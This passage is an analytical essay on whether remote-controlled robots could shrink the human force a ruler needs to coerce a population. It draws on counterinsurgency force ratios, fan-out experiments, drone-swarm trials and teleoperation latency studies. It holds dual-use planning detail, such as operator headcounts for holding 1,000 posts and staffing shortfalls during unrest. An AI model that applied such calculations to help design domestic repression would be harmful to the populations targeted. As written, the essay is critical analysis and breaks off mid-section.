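# Remote-Controlled Robots and the Number of People Needed to Coerce a Population

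## What remote control changes about the use of force at home

A remote-controlled robot is a machine that a person directs from somewhere else by radio, satellite, mobile network or cable, which engineers call teleoperation. Germany used remote-controlled torpedo boats in the First World War, as P. W. Singer mentions in *The Robotics Revolution* (Brookings, 2012), but large numbers of remote-controlled machines came much later. US forces had no ground robots when they first entered Afghanistan, and by 2012 they had more than 12,000, along with more than 8,000 unmanned aircraft.

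Most writing about remote-controlled robots concerns war abroad, but governments also use force on their own inhabitants. Police arrest people, guards secure prisons and ministries, and soldiers clear the streets in a crisis. A ruler who wants to hold down an unwilling population has always needed many of these enforcers. Enforcers can defect, meaning that they desert, refuse to act or join the other side.

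Some people now argue that remote control could reduce the number of enforcers a ruler needs well before any machine can police a city by itself. Robots would replace soldiers at checkpoints, and a small staff in a guarded building would operate the robots. The ruler would then have far fewer people to keep content.

### Why coercion takes so many people

Keeping one guard at a gate around the clock takes 4.2 employees, before allowing for illness or leave, because a week has 168 hours and each guard works 40 of them. The number of employees needed to fill one position around the clock is called the staffing factor. At that rate, keeping two guards at each of 1,000 gates, bridges and substations takes 8,400 people, not counting anyone who searches for opponents.

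Patrols add to this because each can be in only one street at a time. Searches and arrests also need people at the scene. One person has to keep the family in one room while another searches the house, and an arrest takes people to hold the prisoner and a vehicle to drive him away. His cell then becomes another post to guard day and night.

The number of people this work takes doesn't depend much on how many opponents the state has. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, made that point about counterinsurgency, the effort to defeat an armed rebellion among civilians. Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, a US research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces, argued that population control and local security take forces in proportion to the population. He also argued that the static forces that protect people from insurgents, and cut insurgents off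 from their help, will almost certainly outnumber the troops who go out to fight. A later comparison of campaigns, *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, similarly found that strategies centred on the population need more troops per inhabitant than strategies centred on the enemy, because protecting and coercing people takes many troops. Among campaigns abroad, those that relied on coercion also needed more troops than those that tried to win people over.

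Weapons that work from a distance have not so far removed armies' need for large numbers of people on the ground. The United States and Israel opened an air and sea campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and soon neutralised most of its air defences. Yet planners still estimated that a full invasion would take 300,000 to 500,000 troops, according to *US–Israel–Iran War*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA. Invading a country is a different job from policing one's own, so the estimate is not direct evidence about the use of force at home.

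### The benchmark of 20 per 1,000

Planners most often quote a ratio of 20 security personnel, counting both troops and police, for every 1,000 inhabitants. The figure comes largely from Quinlivan's article, which sorted past operations into three bands by their density of security personnel. Peaceful places needed between one and four per 1,000; the United States had about 2.3 sworn police officers, or 3.1 with civilian staff. India's campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab fell in the band from four to ten. Northern Ireland and Malaya, where Britain fought a communist insurgency from 1948 to 1960, were in the top band, both at about 20.

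The benchmark of 20 per 1,000 residents in Malaya depends heavily on who counts as an enforcer. Quinlivan added some 40,000 regular troops to 29,800 regular police and 41,300 special constables, in a population of 5.5 million. Without the special constables, the ratio drops to about 13. Including the Home Guard, which had 210,000 members, not all of them armed or active at any one time, raises it to about 58.

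Quinlivan called his 1995 cases "suggestive rather than definitive", but in a 2003 passage reproduced in OxBlog's *three not so easy pieces contd this* (2003), he wrote that successful strategies for controlling a population had *required* 20 or more per 1,000 people, roughly ten times the density of ordinary policing. The 1995 cases alone do not justify the word "required", since he was unwilling to call several of their outcomes successes. A separate rule calls for 20 troops per 1,000 *insurgents*. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Sir Robert Thompson, a British staff officer in Malaya, said a journalist had invented that rule.

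The US Army and Marine Corps field manual gives a range of 20 to 25 counterinsurgents per 1,000 inhabitants, with 20 as the usual minimum, and warns that any fixed ratio depends on the situation. In *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency*, Goode (2010) judged that these figures were based on Quinlivan's work and compared them with a much wider range of cases.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Source |
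|---|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | Quinlivan |
| UN force in Cambodia | 2.2 | Quinlivan |
| Police in the United States, 1993 | 2.3 | Quinlivan |
| Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | Quinlivan |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | Quinlivan |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | Quinlivan |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 | Quinlivan |
| Algeria under the French, at the peak | nearly 60 | Goode |
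| Chechnya, 2003 | more than 150 | Goode |

The first two rows have the same density but very different outcomes. In Germany 2.2 per 1,000 was ample because the occupiers met almost no resistance. In Cambodia the UN force had no plausible means of coercion and no presence of its own outside the large towns. Goode, who worked at the US Army's Center for Army Analysis, used a database of more than 100 conflicts and found that the number of people required depends on population size, the intensity of the insurgency, and the share of the force that comes from the country itself. The larger that share, the fewer people are needed overall.

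McGrath (2006), a US Army historian, had already challenged the benchmark of 20 per 1,000 in *Boots on the Ground*. He examined seven operations that had generally succeeded and found an average of 10.76 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, with only Kosovo reaching 20. Part of the gap arises because his average leaves out local police, local troops and contractors. He agreed that Quinlivan had been right to count local forces in Malaya, but still thought 20 too high. RAND's *What Have We Learned About Establishing Internal Security in Nation-Building?* gives a similar estimate. Its more successful cases had at least 1,000 foreign soldiers and 150 foreign police per 100,000 inhabitants, or 11.5 per 1,000 combined. McGrath also found that the size of the territory made almost no difference to troop density, which fits Quinlivan's view that the number of troops needed depends on population.

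The ratio of police officers to residents can mislead even in quiet places. The US Justice Department's COPS Office gives the example of Mackinac Island, Michigan, which had 10.22 officers per 1,000 residents in 2022, compared with 1.66 for the state's municipalities as a whole. The island is a tourist resort, and the ratio excludes its summer visitors.

The benchmark of 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents is a rough guide to the force needed against an armed and stubborn opposition, and an overestimate for a population that is resentful but not in armed revolt. Punjab is a more relevant case for a ruler acting inside his own borders. Human rights organisations accused the Indian forces there of routine disappearances and summary executions, and even this harshly punitive campaign took 115,000 people for a population of 20.2 million. In a country of ten million, robots would have to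 reduce a force of about 23,000 people at the density of American peacetime policing, 57,000 at the Punjab density, or 200,000 at the benchmark.

### From direct control to full autonomy

How far remote-controlled robots could reduce the number of people needed to coerce a population depends on how much of each job a person still has to do. Under direct control, an operator steers every movement of one machine. Most of the ground robots that Ukraine uses against Russia work roughly this way, with a soldier using a handheld controller to drive a tracked or wheeled vehicle while watching its camera feed. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), such vehicles are still mostly remotely operated and have autonomous functions only for particular tasks, such as identifying and highlighting enemy positions.

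Under supervisory control, a person gives goals or approvals and the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. The Reaper, a large armed American drone, could already take off, land and fly between waypoints on its own when Singer wrote about it in 2012. Its crew chose the route and targets but did not need to hold the aircraft level.

With remote assistance, a machine runs itself and contacts a person when it needs help. If roadworks block the lane of a driverless taxi such as Waymo's, the car sends a question to a person at a desk, who might suggest a way round. Between questions, that person can help other cars. A fully autonomous machine operates without a person's help. Once the crew sets a warship's close-in gun to automatic, for example, the gun detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires.

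These steps describe tasks better than they describe machines, because the same drone may land by itself but need a person's approval for every shot. The term "autonomous robot" is therefore unclear unless the speaker names the task. A robot at a checkpoint might drive to its place unaided, ask for help when a lorry blocks the road, and switch to direct control when someone refuses to show his papers. Of these tasks, dealing with the refusal is the one that matters for coercion, and it takes the most human attention.

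Remote control changes the headcount at some steps and hardly at all at others. Under direct control, one operator runs one machine, so keeping a machine working around the clock takes 4.2 employees, the same as the gate did. The guard now works indoors, where nobody can shoot him or plead with him. The state needs fewer people only when one person can keep several machines working at once, and robotics researchers call that number of machines fan-out.

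### The claim in four premises

Taken apart, the claim that remote control would let a ruler coerce a population with few people has four premises:

1. Remote control lowers the headcount. The operators, plus the crews who repair, charge and move the machines, must come to fewer people than the enforcers they replace.
2. The link can carry it. Enough video and enough commands must get through, quickly enough, including when somebody is trying to stop them.
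3. Machines can do enough of the work. A robot that watches a square but cannot search a flat leaves the searching to people.
4. The few who remain are easier to keep loyal.

The first three concern numbers and technique. Trials, staffing records and field use can do much to settle them. The fourth concerns politics. The claim holds only if all four hold.

The claim can also fail in part. If robots take over every fixed post and make none of the arrests, the ruler needs thousands fewer guards but still depends on thousands of police who meet the public face to face and can refuse orders. The premises are also in tension. Letting the robots do more of their own driving reduces the load on the communications link and frees operators, but it also moves the case away from remote control and towards the autonomy that the claim was supposed to do without.

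Early evidence from the war in Ukraine suggests that remote control is unlikely to bring a quick reduction in personnel. According to a RAND commentary, ground robots there do not drastically reduce the number of people needed, because someone still has to operate them, but they spare the operator's life when the enemy destroys the machine. Jamming, weather and terrain interrupt radio links. Fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but it limits the robot's range and can break. Wheels and tracks stop at obstacles that a soldier can climb over. A ruler using robots at home would face less jamming and better roads than an army at the front, at least in the planned parts of a city. Quinlivan noted that the squatter settlements around many large cities have no designed road access, and that troops on foot already find them extremely hard to patrol.

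The use of force abroad offers a partial parallel for the fourth premise. Singer argued in the Brookings commentary that unmanned aircraft had removed the last political barrier to war, since a president who puts no one's son or daughter in danger has no condolence letters to write. By his count, the United States had carried out more than 350 drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 without a vote in Congress. Taking people out of danger can therefore weaken a check on those who order force. But Singer was describing voters' dislike of casualties, whereas the check on domestic repression is that enforcers may refuse to act. A ruler who replaced 30,000 soldiers with 300 operators could select and watch each of them far more closely and pay them more, but each operator who walked out would remove as much force as 100 soldiers would.

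## How many robots one person can run: models and tests

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can run, depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. A patrol robot that runs by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up one minute of its operator's time in every ten. In theory, one operator could run ten such robots by helping each in turn, returning to the first just as it needed help again.

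Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, turned this into a formula in 2003. They were computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, and they wanted to measure how far a robot stretches one person's attention. They began with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is the interaction time divided by the whole cycle. For the patrol robot the share is a tenth. Fan-out is that share turned upside down:

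fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot under direct control makes progress only while somebody steers it, so its neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to one. Designers can raise fan-out by making the robot more independent or quicker to instruct, but these two aims can conflict. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic, which might run unattended for a long time but whose orders could take so long to write that no time is saved. They also pointed out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because a slow robot takes longer to get into trouble. The lost speed matters little at a fixed post but a great deal in a chase.

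### Waiting for the operator

The formula gives the right answer only if every robot gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption for UAVs, or drones. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two drones need help at once, one of them has to queue. A drone may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell added both kinds of waiting to the time that each robot costs:

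fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

When robots don't have to wait for help, this formula gives the same answer as the simpler one. If the patrol robot waits an average of two minutes for its one minute of help, fan-out falls from ten to four.

An experiment to measure the waits put 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, in charge of four simulated drones each on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves. The participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the test, gave the orders to arm and fire. They took a mean of 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone. The mean wait was 35 seconds when a drone was queuing for attention and 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all the time lost in sessions with few changes of plan, and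 72 per cent in sessions with many.

Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on which of four kinds of computer support a participant had. The drop was smallest when the computer armed and fired by itself unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Under heavy load, the computer's advice on how to spread out the work made things worse, because participants kept adjusting the schedule while drones elsewhere needed their attention. Only three people used each kind of support, so the percentages are rough.

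The large share of unnoticed problems makes it harder to replace guards with robots. Cummings and Mitchell noted that operators lose awareness when they are bored as well as when they are overworked, and watching twenty quiet gates through a night shift is boring.

### Tests with simulated robots

By the time of that study, simulation estimates of how many machines one person can run ranged from one to 12 for aircraft and from one to eight for ground vehicles. Much of that variation comes from differences in the machines and their surroundings.

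In their 2004 conference paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured this by giving people more robots than they could use and counting how many were moving at any moment. In each race, eight people with 18 robots each competed to find ten targets in a simulated maze. The researchers offered prize money because some earlier paid volunteers had made little effort. One type of robot drove straight ahead and stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off obstacles and kept trying, and a third planned a path around obstacles within range of its sensors. The table shows the average number of robots a person kept moving.

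| Robot | Maze with 35% obstacles | Maze with 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, map too big for the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off them | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

With the same controls, the number of robots one person could run at once, called fan-out, ranged from one to nine. When the researchers made the bouncing robot five times faster, its fan-out dropped from 4.44 to 1.62. They acknowledged that their simulated robots never crashed, so people trusted them more than they would trust real ones. No one in the maze tried to stop the robots, either.

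Adding robots also stops helping once there is no more work for them, which Olsen and Goodrich called task saturation. Two targets need at most two robots, and robots that all start from one corner get in each other's way. This limit matters for a search or a cordon, where only so many robots fit in a street, but hardly matters for fixed posts, since a thousand gates can use a thousand robots. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found task saturation again when several operators shared the work (*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, 2010), so adding operators doesn't remove it.

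A larger team can also perform worse overall even when it does more work. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people controlled teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots and had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze before it blew up. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map, a stand-in for identifying something on a camera feed. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. But people with six or eight robots left more robots behind in the maze than people with two or four. The best team size was between four and six. As the teams grew, people also became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

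Crandall and Cummings tried four published methods of predicting the best team size, and none was consistently accurate. The basic formula gave different answers depending on how many robots the test had used. People with only two robots kept interfering with them, so the measured neglect time was short and the predicted fan-out was low. Including waiting time made the predictions steadier, but they were too low.

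Neglect time depends on the person as well as the robot. When Olsen and Wood timed robots left alone in the maze, the robots lasted longer than they did in real use, because people redirected them early or did not trust them with longer errands. Two decades later, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) split neglect time into how long the robot can manage by itself and how long the person thinks it can. Goodrich, who had helped devise the original formula, was a coauthor. In the paper's model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit on how many robots one person can manage, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the person's estimate departs from what the robot can do. The team's own study supported the paper's prediction that the two most common older models overestimate fan-out.

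Trust is likely to be a bigger problem in policing than in a maze. An operator responsible for a robot facing an angry crowd would probably check it more often than necessary, which would reduce the number of robots he can run.

Mau (2007), however, found in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* that the largest team one person can manage is always at least as big as fan-out, and can be bigger when task lengths vary. Mau used mathematics and simulation, treating the human as a resource to schedule, which leaves out boredom and distrust of the robots. The result suggests that good scheduling could win back some of the lost capacity, but it doesn't contradict the tests with people.

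In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced drone pilots supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting the outsides of city buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed the drones moving around a three-dimensional model of the district. The drones did the routine flying, and the pilot could take manual control of only one at a time. Three times in each seven-minute session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilot what was going on.

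| Drones per pilot | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, as the pilot rated it (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Doubling the fleet from five to ten nearly doubled the work done, but the pilots' grasp of what the drones were doing fell by about a quarter. That trade-off may be acceptable for inspecting buildings, but it is a poor one for a ruler whose machines are dealing with people, because most of the operator's job is knowing which machine is in trouble and why. Output per drone fell at 15, perhaps partly because the district had only 532 points to inspect. With 15 drones, pilots mostly left the autopilot alone and responded to alarms. One pilot thought five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and said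 of 15, "I only do in a simulator."

These studies are few and small. *How many Robots is too many?*, a review of work since 2000 on one person running several robots, found 658 records and kept 35 that met its criteria. It describes information on such systems as scarce.

### One commander and a hundred machines

Military trials have used far larger numbers. In OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, teams tested swarms of ground and air vehicles at urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the people who commanded one of these swarms. The commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and in the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore physiological sensors. In one especially demanding exercise lasting several days, they were overloaded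 only 3 per cent of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum. However, Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders still completed their missions.

One person could supervise a hundred vehicles by picking a "play" and making small adjustments to it, as a quarterback does in American football, Adams explained in an account from Oregon State University. She said a single human cannot drive that many vehicles individually.

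*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another team in the programme, describes how such orders work. To have an area searched from the air, the operator draws a circle on a map of the site. The software splits the area into pieces, the drones bid for them, and each winner flies to its piece. The operator can chain orders so that one begins when another succeeds. On the display, ground that a drone has just seen appears in full colour, then fades over twenty minutes as the information goes stale. Operators seldom need to pick out a single drone, but the developers and "swarm health engineers" do, and a ratio of one commander to 100 vehicles does not count those people.

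A person said to control a hundred drones may therefore have little control over what each one does. One person can launch them all with a single command, or send them to search a district if software decides which drone goes where, but neither involves deciding what each drone does to the person in front of it. The OFFSET workload figures don't show how much control commanders had over each vehicle, because they measure how hard the commanders worked, not whether each vehicle acted correctly.

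In three experiments reported in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found that large teams of machines require group commands, which reduce the operator's ability to see and direct each machine. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* proposes dividing the work among people instead. A commander gives one order to the whole team, operators give orders to single robots, and coordinators handle robots that depend on one another.

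In repression, group orders would suit surveillance best, because one order can send forty drones over a neighbourhood. At a checkpoint, a human has to decide whether to stop each person, unless the ruler is willing to leave that decision to the machine.

### Holding 1,000 posts

The staffing factor of 4.2 does not account for leave and illness. It is not extreme to assume that leave, illness and training take an average of five hours out of an employee's 40-hour week. He is then at his post for 35 hours, and filling all 168 hours of the week takes 4.8 employees.

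A ruler who has to hold 1,000 posts around the clock needs 4,800 people, whether they stand guard themselves or control robots directly, with one robot at each post.

At a ratio of one operator for every five robots (1:5), 200 operators are on duty and the total staff is 960, a reduction of 3,840 people. A country of ten million policed at the American peacetime density would have about 23,000 security personnel, so the reduction would equal a sixth of the force. The reductions shrink quickly beyond 1:5. Moving to 1:10 cuts another 480 people, and moving from there to 1:20 cuts 240 more.

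The figure of 960 includes only operators, not support crews. At 1:5, support crews of 3.84 employees per robot would cancel the whole saving. Each further rise in fan-out saves so few operators that crew size soon matters more than how many robots one person can watch.

Whether 1:5 is realistic depends on the post. An operator with five robots has 12 minutes an hour for each, if he does nothing else. Cummings and Mitchell cited several studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, which would leave about eight and a half minutes for each robot. A bridge at night or the fence of a substation might need less than that. At a checkpoint where someone arrives every two minutes and takes 30 seconds of the operator's attention, each robot takes 15 minutes an hour, so one operator can't run five.

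### When the calls come together

A quiet week's average workload is a poor guide to how many operators a ruler will need during unrest. If 500 robots each need three minutes of help an hour, they need 1,500 minutes between them, enough to occupy 25 operators without a pause. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites an earlier study in which an intervention in remote driving took a similar time, 161 seconds on average. If unrest breaks out and each robot calls for help six times an hour, for five minutes each time, the same 500 robots would occupy 250 operators.

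| | Quiet hour | Unrest |
|---|---|---|
| Help each robot needs per hour | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Operators, if they are never idle | 25 | 250 |
| Operator-to-machine ratio | 1:20 | 1:2 |
| Operators, if they are busy 70% of the time | 36 | 358 |
| Employees needed to keep the 25 or 250 seats filled around the clock | 120 | 1,200 |

The ratio falls from one operator per 20 robots to one per two just when the ruler most wants force. Calling in off-duty staff would not solve this. A ruler who has hired for quiet hours has 120 operators in all, fewer than half of the 250 needed at once. He must either keep several times as many trained operators as he normally needs or accept that many robots will stand idle during a crisis.

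Unrest in one place is much easier to handle. If only 50 of the 500 robots are in the troubled city, the whole fleet needs 48 operators, and a staff of 120 could provide them for a while on 12-hour shifts. A staff that small is not enough when many cities rise at once, which is also when a conventional force runs out of men. An army can then send cooks and clerks to stand at a roadblock, but whether they could operate robots would depend on how much training the job takes.

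Random bunching of calls is a separate problem, and better organisation can largely solve it. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn to handle objects, estimates that one operator overseeing ten of them would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages put no limit on how many robots might call at the same moment.

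If each of 36 operators looks after 14 of the 500 robots in quiet hours, and calls arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about four minutes. If any of the 36 can take any call, as in a call centre, the average wait falls below a second. Whetten and colleagues found in simulations that operators may do better when they work below full capacity.

Sharing the calls works because robots normally have trouble for unrelated reasons, but in an uprising they all have trouble for the same reason. However well the 36 operators shared the work, they could then supply only 2,160 of the 15,000 minutes of help needed each hour, about a seventh.

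Large, sudden changes in the number of robots also make people worse at watching them. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, recruited 34 people online to watch seven-second clips of simulated drones and name the colour of one that vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. When the number jumped by eight, people did worse than when they watched the same number without a jump, and several described feeling panicked. The volunteers were not trained operators, and the test covered only watching, much of which software could do. The effect might be smaller in a professional control room, or larger because the people on the screen would be real.

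Even without unrest, moving robots can need their operator's attention at the same time. Nickerson and Skiena considered one operator with three semi-autonomous cars that he must steer through roundabouts. If the cars control their own speed, he can space them so that no two reach a roundabout together. He can't guarantee this when the surrounding traffic sets their speed, so the safe course is to send them through the city one at a time. A crowd has more influence than ordinary traffic over where robots go and when they get stuck.

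The obvious remedy is to let the robots decide more for themselves when operators fall behind. Nickerson and Skiena found this ironic, because the situations that overload an operator tend to be the complicated ones in which people would want a human to decide. The ruler's force would then run by remote control on ordinary days and largely by itself during an uprising.

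## Delay, bandwidth and lost signals

An operator can help a robot only if its pictures and his commands arrive in time. The delay in sending either one is called latency. One-way latency is the time a picture or command takes to arrive, and round-trip latency is the total for both directions. If one-way latency is 150 milliseconds (ms) in each direction, the operator sees the result of a command at least 300 ms after he sends it.

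### Where the delay comes from

Suppose a man steps off the kerb in front of a robot. The camera captures the scene, a chip compresses the video, the network carries it, and the operator's computer decompresses and displays it. The operator then takes about 200 ms to react, the usual human reaction time according to *ExtremControl* (2026), a study of a remotely controlled humanoid robot. His command travels back over the network, and the robot's motors or brakes need time to act on it.

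The network can be a small part of the total delay. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, measured a typical delay of 62 ms for video over Wi-Fi and only 8 to 10 ms for commands going the other way. A command is a few bytes and needs no compression, so most of the 62 ms probably came from preparing and unpacking the video.

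The machine can be slower than either. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested a real car over a mobile network and found that the steering could lag by up to 750 ms, largely because of the car's steering system. The researchers considered the car safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h, a speed at which it travels about four metres in 750 ms.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), from a team linked to the robot maker AgiBot, puts the total delay into a formula:

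total delay = command transmission + processing + response of the slowest body part + video

The parts move at the same time, so only the slowest one counts toward the delay. Processing can add much more delay than its computing time. Some software filters that smooth an operator's hand movements take less than 0.01 ms to compute but delay the robot's motion by more than 200 ms at certain speeds of movement. A faster computer would not fix this delay.

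Better engineering can remove much of the delay. *ExtremControl* reached 54 ms from the operator's movement to the robot's. Distance, however, sets a minimum. A geostationary satellite orbits at a height of about 35,800 km, so a signal must travel at least 71,600 km up and down. At the speed of light this takes 0.24 seconds from operator to robot and 0.48 seconds for the round trip. A satellite in low orbit, about 550 km up, adds about 4 ms one-way at best.

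Light in optical fibre covers 1,000 km in about 5 ms. A ruler could therefore put all his operators in the capital, and distance would add very little delay if cables carried the signal most of the way.

### What delay does to an operator

When a robot drifts to the left, its operator steers right. If the video is delayed, he still sees the robot drifting, so he steers further right. By the time the video shows the robot turning, it has swung too far, and he corrects in the other direction. Each correction responds to a position the robot has already left, and the swings can grow until the robot hits something.

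Operators avoid this by making a small movement, stopping, and waiting to see the result. This keeps the robot under control, but each step takes a full signal round trip plus the operator's reaction time. In the AgiBot experiment, operators moved a simulated robot hand to a target 2 cm across. They took about 13 seconds on average with almost no delay, 26 seconds with an extra 200 ms, and 62 seconds with an extra 800 ms. Reducing the delay below about 100 ms brought little further improvement. Each average comes from only ten trials.

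A slower operator can also run fewer robots. Suppose a robot works alone for two minutes and then needs the operator to guide it through one movement like those in the experiment. By the basic fan-out formula, one person could run about ten such robots if the movement takes 13 seconds, between five and six if it takes 26, and about three if it takes 62.

Some tasks tolerate delay much better than others. *ExtremControl* reports that adding delay to a humanoid robot cut the share of table-tennis balls it returned from 80 to 20 per cent, and the time it could balance a ball from 7.3 seconds to 1.5. Stacking cubes slowed only from 7.6 seconds to 10.1. Opening a gate or inspecting a bag on a table is like stacking cubes. Holding on to someone who is pulling away is closer to table tennis, because the person has already moved by the time the operator sees it.

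### When remote driving breaks down

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked ten volunteers to steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick. They delayed the commands by 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100. Speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 ms. The volunteers' brain signals changed earlier, between 100 and 200 ms, in ways that usually accompany a heavier mental load. The volunteers were apparently working harder to drive as well as before, which matters for an operator who must do so for a whole shift or with several robots.

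Khalil and Kwon had software, rather than a person, steer a simulated car from its camera video at a target speed of 30 km/h. They added delay either to the video alone or to both the video and the commands, and ran each combination 30 times.

| Delay added to video | Delay added to commands | Runs that finished the route |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% |
| 75 ms | None | 93% |
| 150 ms | None | 50% |
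| 225 ms | None | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 ms of added delay. The link already had some delay, and the video was typically 211 ms late in total when half the runs failed. Human drivers might do better than this software because they can anticipate a bend and slow down, as Chen's volunteers slowed down when the delay grew.

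*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments with human drivers. People could generally steer when the video was less than 100 ms late, but their performance fell quickly at longer delays, and steering became nearly impossible above 500 ms.

These limits depend on speed. In 300 ms, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) covers three metres, while a robot at walking pace covers about 40 centimetres. Slow robots can therefore work with delays that would cause a car to crash. But a man running near the robot at five metres per second will be a metre and a half from where a picture 300 ms old shows him.

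A delay that keeps changing is harder to handle than a steady one, because the operator can't learn to allow for it. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) concludes this from earlier studies, at least where the steady delay is small. Mobile networks produce this kind of variation. When Fezeu and colleagues tested a research car's links in Minneapolis, video frames took about 48 per cent longer to arrive with a poor signal than with a good one. Switching from one mast to another raised the delay by up to 85 per cent, and the connection sometimes jumped back and forth between masts as the car turned corners. A patrol robot would face the same problem, but a robot at a gate would be less exposed to it because it stays in one place.

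### The delays that driverless-vehicle companies report

Companies that run driverless vehicles on public roads accept average one-way delays from 100 ms to at least 300 ms between the vehicles and their remote staff. These figures come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the office of US senator Edward J. Markey, who wrote to seven of the companies in February 2026 to ask for their average and worst delays.

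| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to staff, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

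Doubling Waymo's one-way figures gives a round trip of about 300 ms for its American staff and 500 ms for its staff in the Philippines, not counting human reaction time. Chen and colleagues suggested a maximum delay of 400 ms for steering a robot directly.

Waymo can accept such delays because its staff don't steer. They answer the car's questions, and the car decides what to do with the answers. In its reply to Markey, Waymo wrote that it had never used remote driving because remote driving is "far more sensitive to latency" than assistance. Tesla lets its staff steer, but only as a last resort. They can take control when the car is almost stopped, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h).

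Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that delay should not matter because its lorries carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if a remote worker fails to respond for any reason. Markey's office noted that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous, so each company sets its own limit.

The companies also said that their vehicles would reject bad advice. Markey's office doubted this, citing a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. It is unknown whether delay contributed.

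Markey's office and Waymo disagree about whether distance matters. Waymo argued that the route through the network counts for more, because its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures show much longer delays for staff overseas. Both points hold, at different scales. Light needs only 8 ms to cover 1,000 miles of fibre but about 60 ms to cover 12,000 km, which would account for more than half of the extra 100 ms to the Philippines. Distance would therefore add less delay for a ruler whose operators work in his own country.

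### How much video a channel can carry

Even a fast link can carry only so much. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information without errors:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

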